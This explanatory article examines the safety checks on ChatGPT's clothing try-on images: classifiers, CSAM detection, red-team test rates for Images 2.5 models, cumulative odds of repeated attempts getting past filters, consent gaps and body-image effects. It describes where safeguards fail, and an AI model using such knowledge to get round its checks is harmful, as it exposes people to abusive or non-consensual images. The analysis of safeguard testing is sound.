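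1. **Before generation.** A language model checks whether the request breaks OpenAI's rules. If it does, ChatGPT refuses.
2. **On the way in.** A separate safety model examines all the text and pictures going to the generator. OpenAI also analyses the pictures and the request together, to detect harmful edits.
3. **On the way out.** The safety model examines the finished image before the user sees it, and blocks it if it breaks the rules.

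Looking at the picture and the request together is particularly important for try-on, because harmless pictures can be combined into a harmful one. For example, a user could upload a child's school portrait and a shop's picture of an evening dress with a plunging neckline, then ask to see the child in the dress.

However, none of these checks can establish consent. A photo that a shopper took of a colleague looks as ordinary to a safety model as a photo of the shopper. If the finished picture shows the colleague in a winter coat, the model may not flag it, even if the colleague would have refused. OpenAI could compare each new photo with a verified picture of the account holder, but that would involve the kind of face recognition that privacy laws treat most strictly. It would also stop people from trying a scarf on a photo of their mother before her birthday, whether or not she had agreed.

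The checks can also block innocent requests, which may be why OpenAI's older GPT-Image-2 returned no picture for some of Alibaba's test samples. Shoppers may well see more refusals for swimwear or a low-cut dress than for a parka.

### Photos of children

OpenAI has additional procedures for child sexual abuse material. It uses hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Hash matching can't find images that nobody has identified yet, so OpenAI also uses a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn. OpenAI reports cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and investigates further when there is evidence that abuse is continuing.

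On 16 November 2026, six weeks after the try-on launch, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* that it was offering vetted organisations a free new classifier for detecting images of such abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

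Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show abuse. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%. The 100 is invented, but the near-doubling follows from OpenAI's figures. Parents would have fewer innocent family photos flagged by mistake.

OpenAI also introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abusive material. It removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, though they can still reach specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

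These measures are aimed at abuse, and OpenAI's try-on instructions don't cover a parent who wants to see a raincoat on a seven-year-old. Google's rule against photos of children is sensible to follow in ChatGPT too. A size chart is more useful for children's clothes anyway, because children outgrow them so quickly.

### How often do unsafe pictures get through?

OpenAI tested the whole system, including the checks, with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. An automated grader sorted the results into three groups: the user got a safe image, the system blocked the request or the image, or the user saw an unsafe image. Sunburst and Flare are the two versions of Images 2.5.

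| Test prompts | Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | Safe image | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| | Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| | Unsafe image shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | Safe image | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| | Blocked | 89.1% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| | Unsafe image shown | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |

Overall, the system usually turned a bad request into a harmless picture. It rarely did so with sexual prompts, so preventing unsafe sexual images depended almost entirely on blocking. If the blocking failed, users would presumably see far more of these images than the bottom row shows.

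Sunburst showed unsafe sexual images about a quarter as often as Images 2.0, but the difference is probably only a few images. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sexual prompts. All nine percentages in that part of the table are consistent with 193 prompts. If that is the number, Sunburst showed one unsafe image, Flare two and Images 2.0 four.

OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. With one failure for Sunburst against four for the other model, there would at best be three such prompts, with Sunburst passing all three. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so this difference could easily be luck. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown, either overall or in any category.

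Two other categories matter for pictures of real people. For "abuse", the share of unsafe images shown was 1.69% for Sunburst and 2.54% for both Flare and Images 2.0. A mixed category includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", religious satire and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Its rates were 1.64% for Sunburst, 1.53% for Flare and 2.08% for Images 2.0, but the rate for compromising pictures alone could be higher or lower. OpenAI says it runs several sets of tests on higher-risk categories involving minors, but the published results don't list them separately.

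OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, the version that probably makes the try-on images now. The rates above apply to the 2.5 models with the safeguards they had in September. A newer model with different safeguards could do better or worse.

### Why 1% in a test isn't 1% in use

Sunburst's 1.09% rate of unsafe images applies to prompts written to cause trouble. It can't be used to estimate how many of the 4 billion images that OpenAI said in November people create each week with its tools are unsafe, because most people ask for things like birthday cards.

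A better estimate would need another number:

unsafe images shown = images requested × share of requests that are harmful attempts × share of attempts that succeed

If one request in 10,000 were a harmful attempt, 4 billion requests would include 400,000 attempts, and about 4,400 would succeed at Sunburst's rate. If only one request in a million were harmful, about 44 attempts would succeed. Both shares are guesses, and OpenAI says its results don't represent how often such prompts occur in real traffic.

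The success rate could also be different outside the test. Many real attempts are probably cruder than OpenAI's prompts and easier to block. But a determined person can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0109)ⁿ

If 50 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting past the filter would be 42%. That is likely too high for someone who keeps repeating the same idea, because a filter that blocks a request once will probably block a similar one. Still, a low success rate per prompt doesn't by itself stop a persistent user.

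More importantly for try-on, OpenAI's test leaves out the kind of failure that The Atlantic found. It measures what happens when people ask for forbidden images, but ordinary shoppers only want to see how clothes look on them. To estimate the risk to them, OpenAI would need to run thousands of normal try-ons, with people of different ages and builds, and count how often the generator sexualised someone. A published rate per try-on would be much more useful to shoppers than the figures in the table.

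The test also doesn't count harm from lack of consent. A convincing picture of a colleague in a party dress, made without asking them, could pass as safe and still upset them when coworkers share it.

### Can try-on images make people feel worse about their bodies?

None of the nine categories in OpenAI's safety test covers how an image makes the user feel, so a try-on image could pass every check and still leave a shopper unhappy with their body.

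Yang, Xiong and colleagues found that lifelike avatars could threaten the self-image of larger shoppers, who then bought less. This gives some reason for concern, but the avatars weren't generated photos, and a fall in purchases doesn't measure body satisfaction, since people can feel good or bad about themselves whether or not they buy a dress.

A picture made from the user's own photo could affect them more than an avatar would, because it is harder to dismiss as a cartoon. It could also affect them less, because they have seen the photo before and chose to upload it.

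An inaccurate picture could also harm users. If ChatGPT makes shoppers look slimmer, as Google's tool did in Fortune's tests, they may enjoy the picture at first. When the clothes arrive, they would be comparing their reflection with a thinner version of themselves in the same outfit. Most people know that a fashion model has a different body from theirs, but they may not know that ChatGPT changed their own.

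The feature could plausibly help some users too. Shops mostly show clothes on slim models, so a larger shopper may rarely see a dress on a body like theirs. An accurate try-on image would show them how it looks, and they might be pleasantly surprised. If they don't like the dress, they can at least find out at home rather than in a changing room.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly assigning people to see the same clothes on the shop's models, on accurate pictures of themselves, or on pictures that made them look slimmer by a known amount. Participants would rate their satisfaction with their bodies before and after. Comparing the accurate pictures with the shop's models would show the effect of try-on itself, and comparing the slimmed pictures with the accurate ones would show the effect of the slimming error.

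Psychologists usually report such a difference as an effect size:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people who saw themselves averaged 58 out of 100, people who saw models averaged 62, and s was 20, then d would be −0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

Detecting an effect that small takes about 400 people in each group, according to a common rule of thumb (16/d²) that gives an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. A study with 40 people in each group could easily miss it, and researchers might wrongly conclude that try-on is harmless.

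Researchers also can't learn much from a single session about someone who tries on clothes every evening for a year. ChatGPT makes that easy by keeping the reference photo and saving the images. Longer studies would be most important for people who already worry a lot about their appearance, particularly teenagers. Until those studies are done, a shopper who notices that the pictures put them in a bad mood has a good enough reason to delete the photo and shop without the feature.
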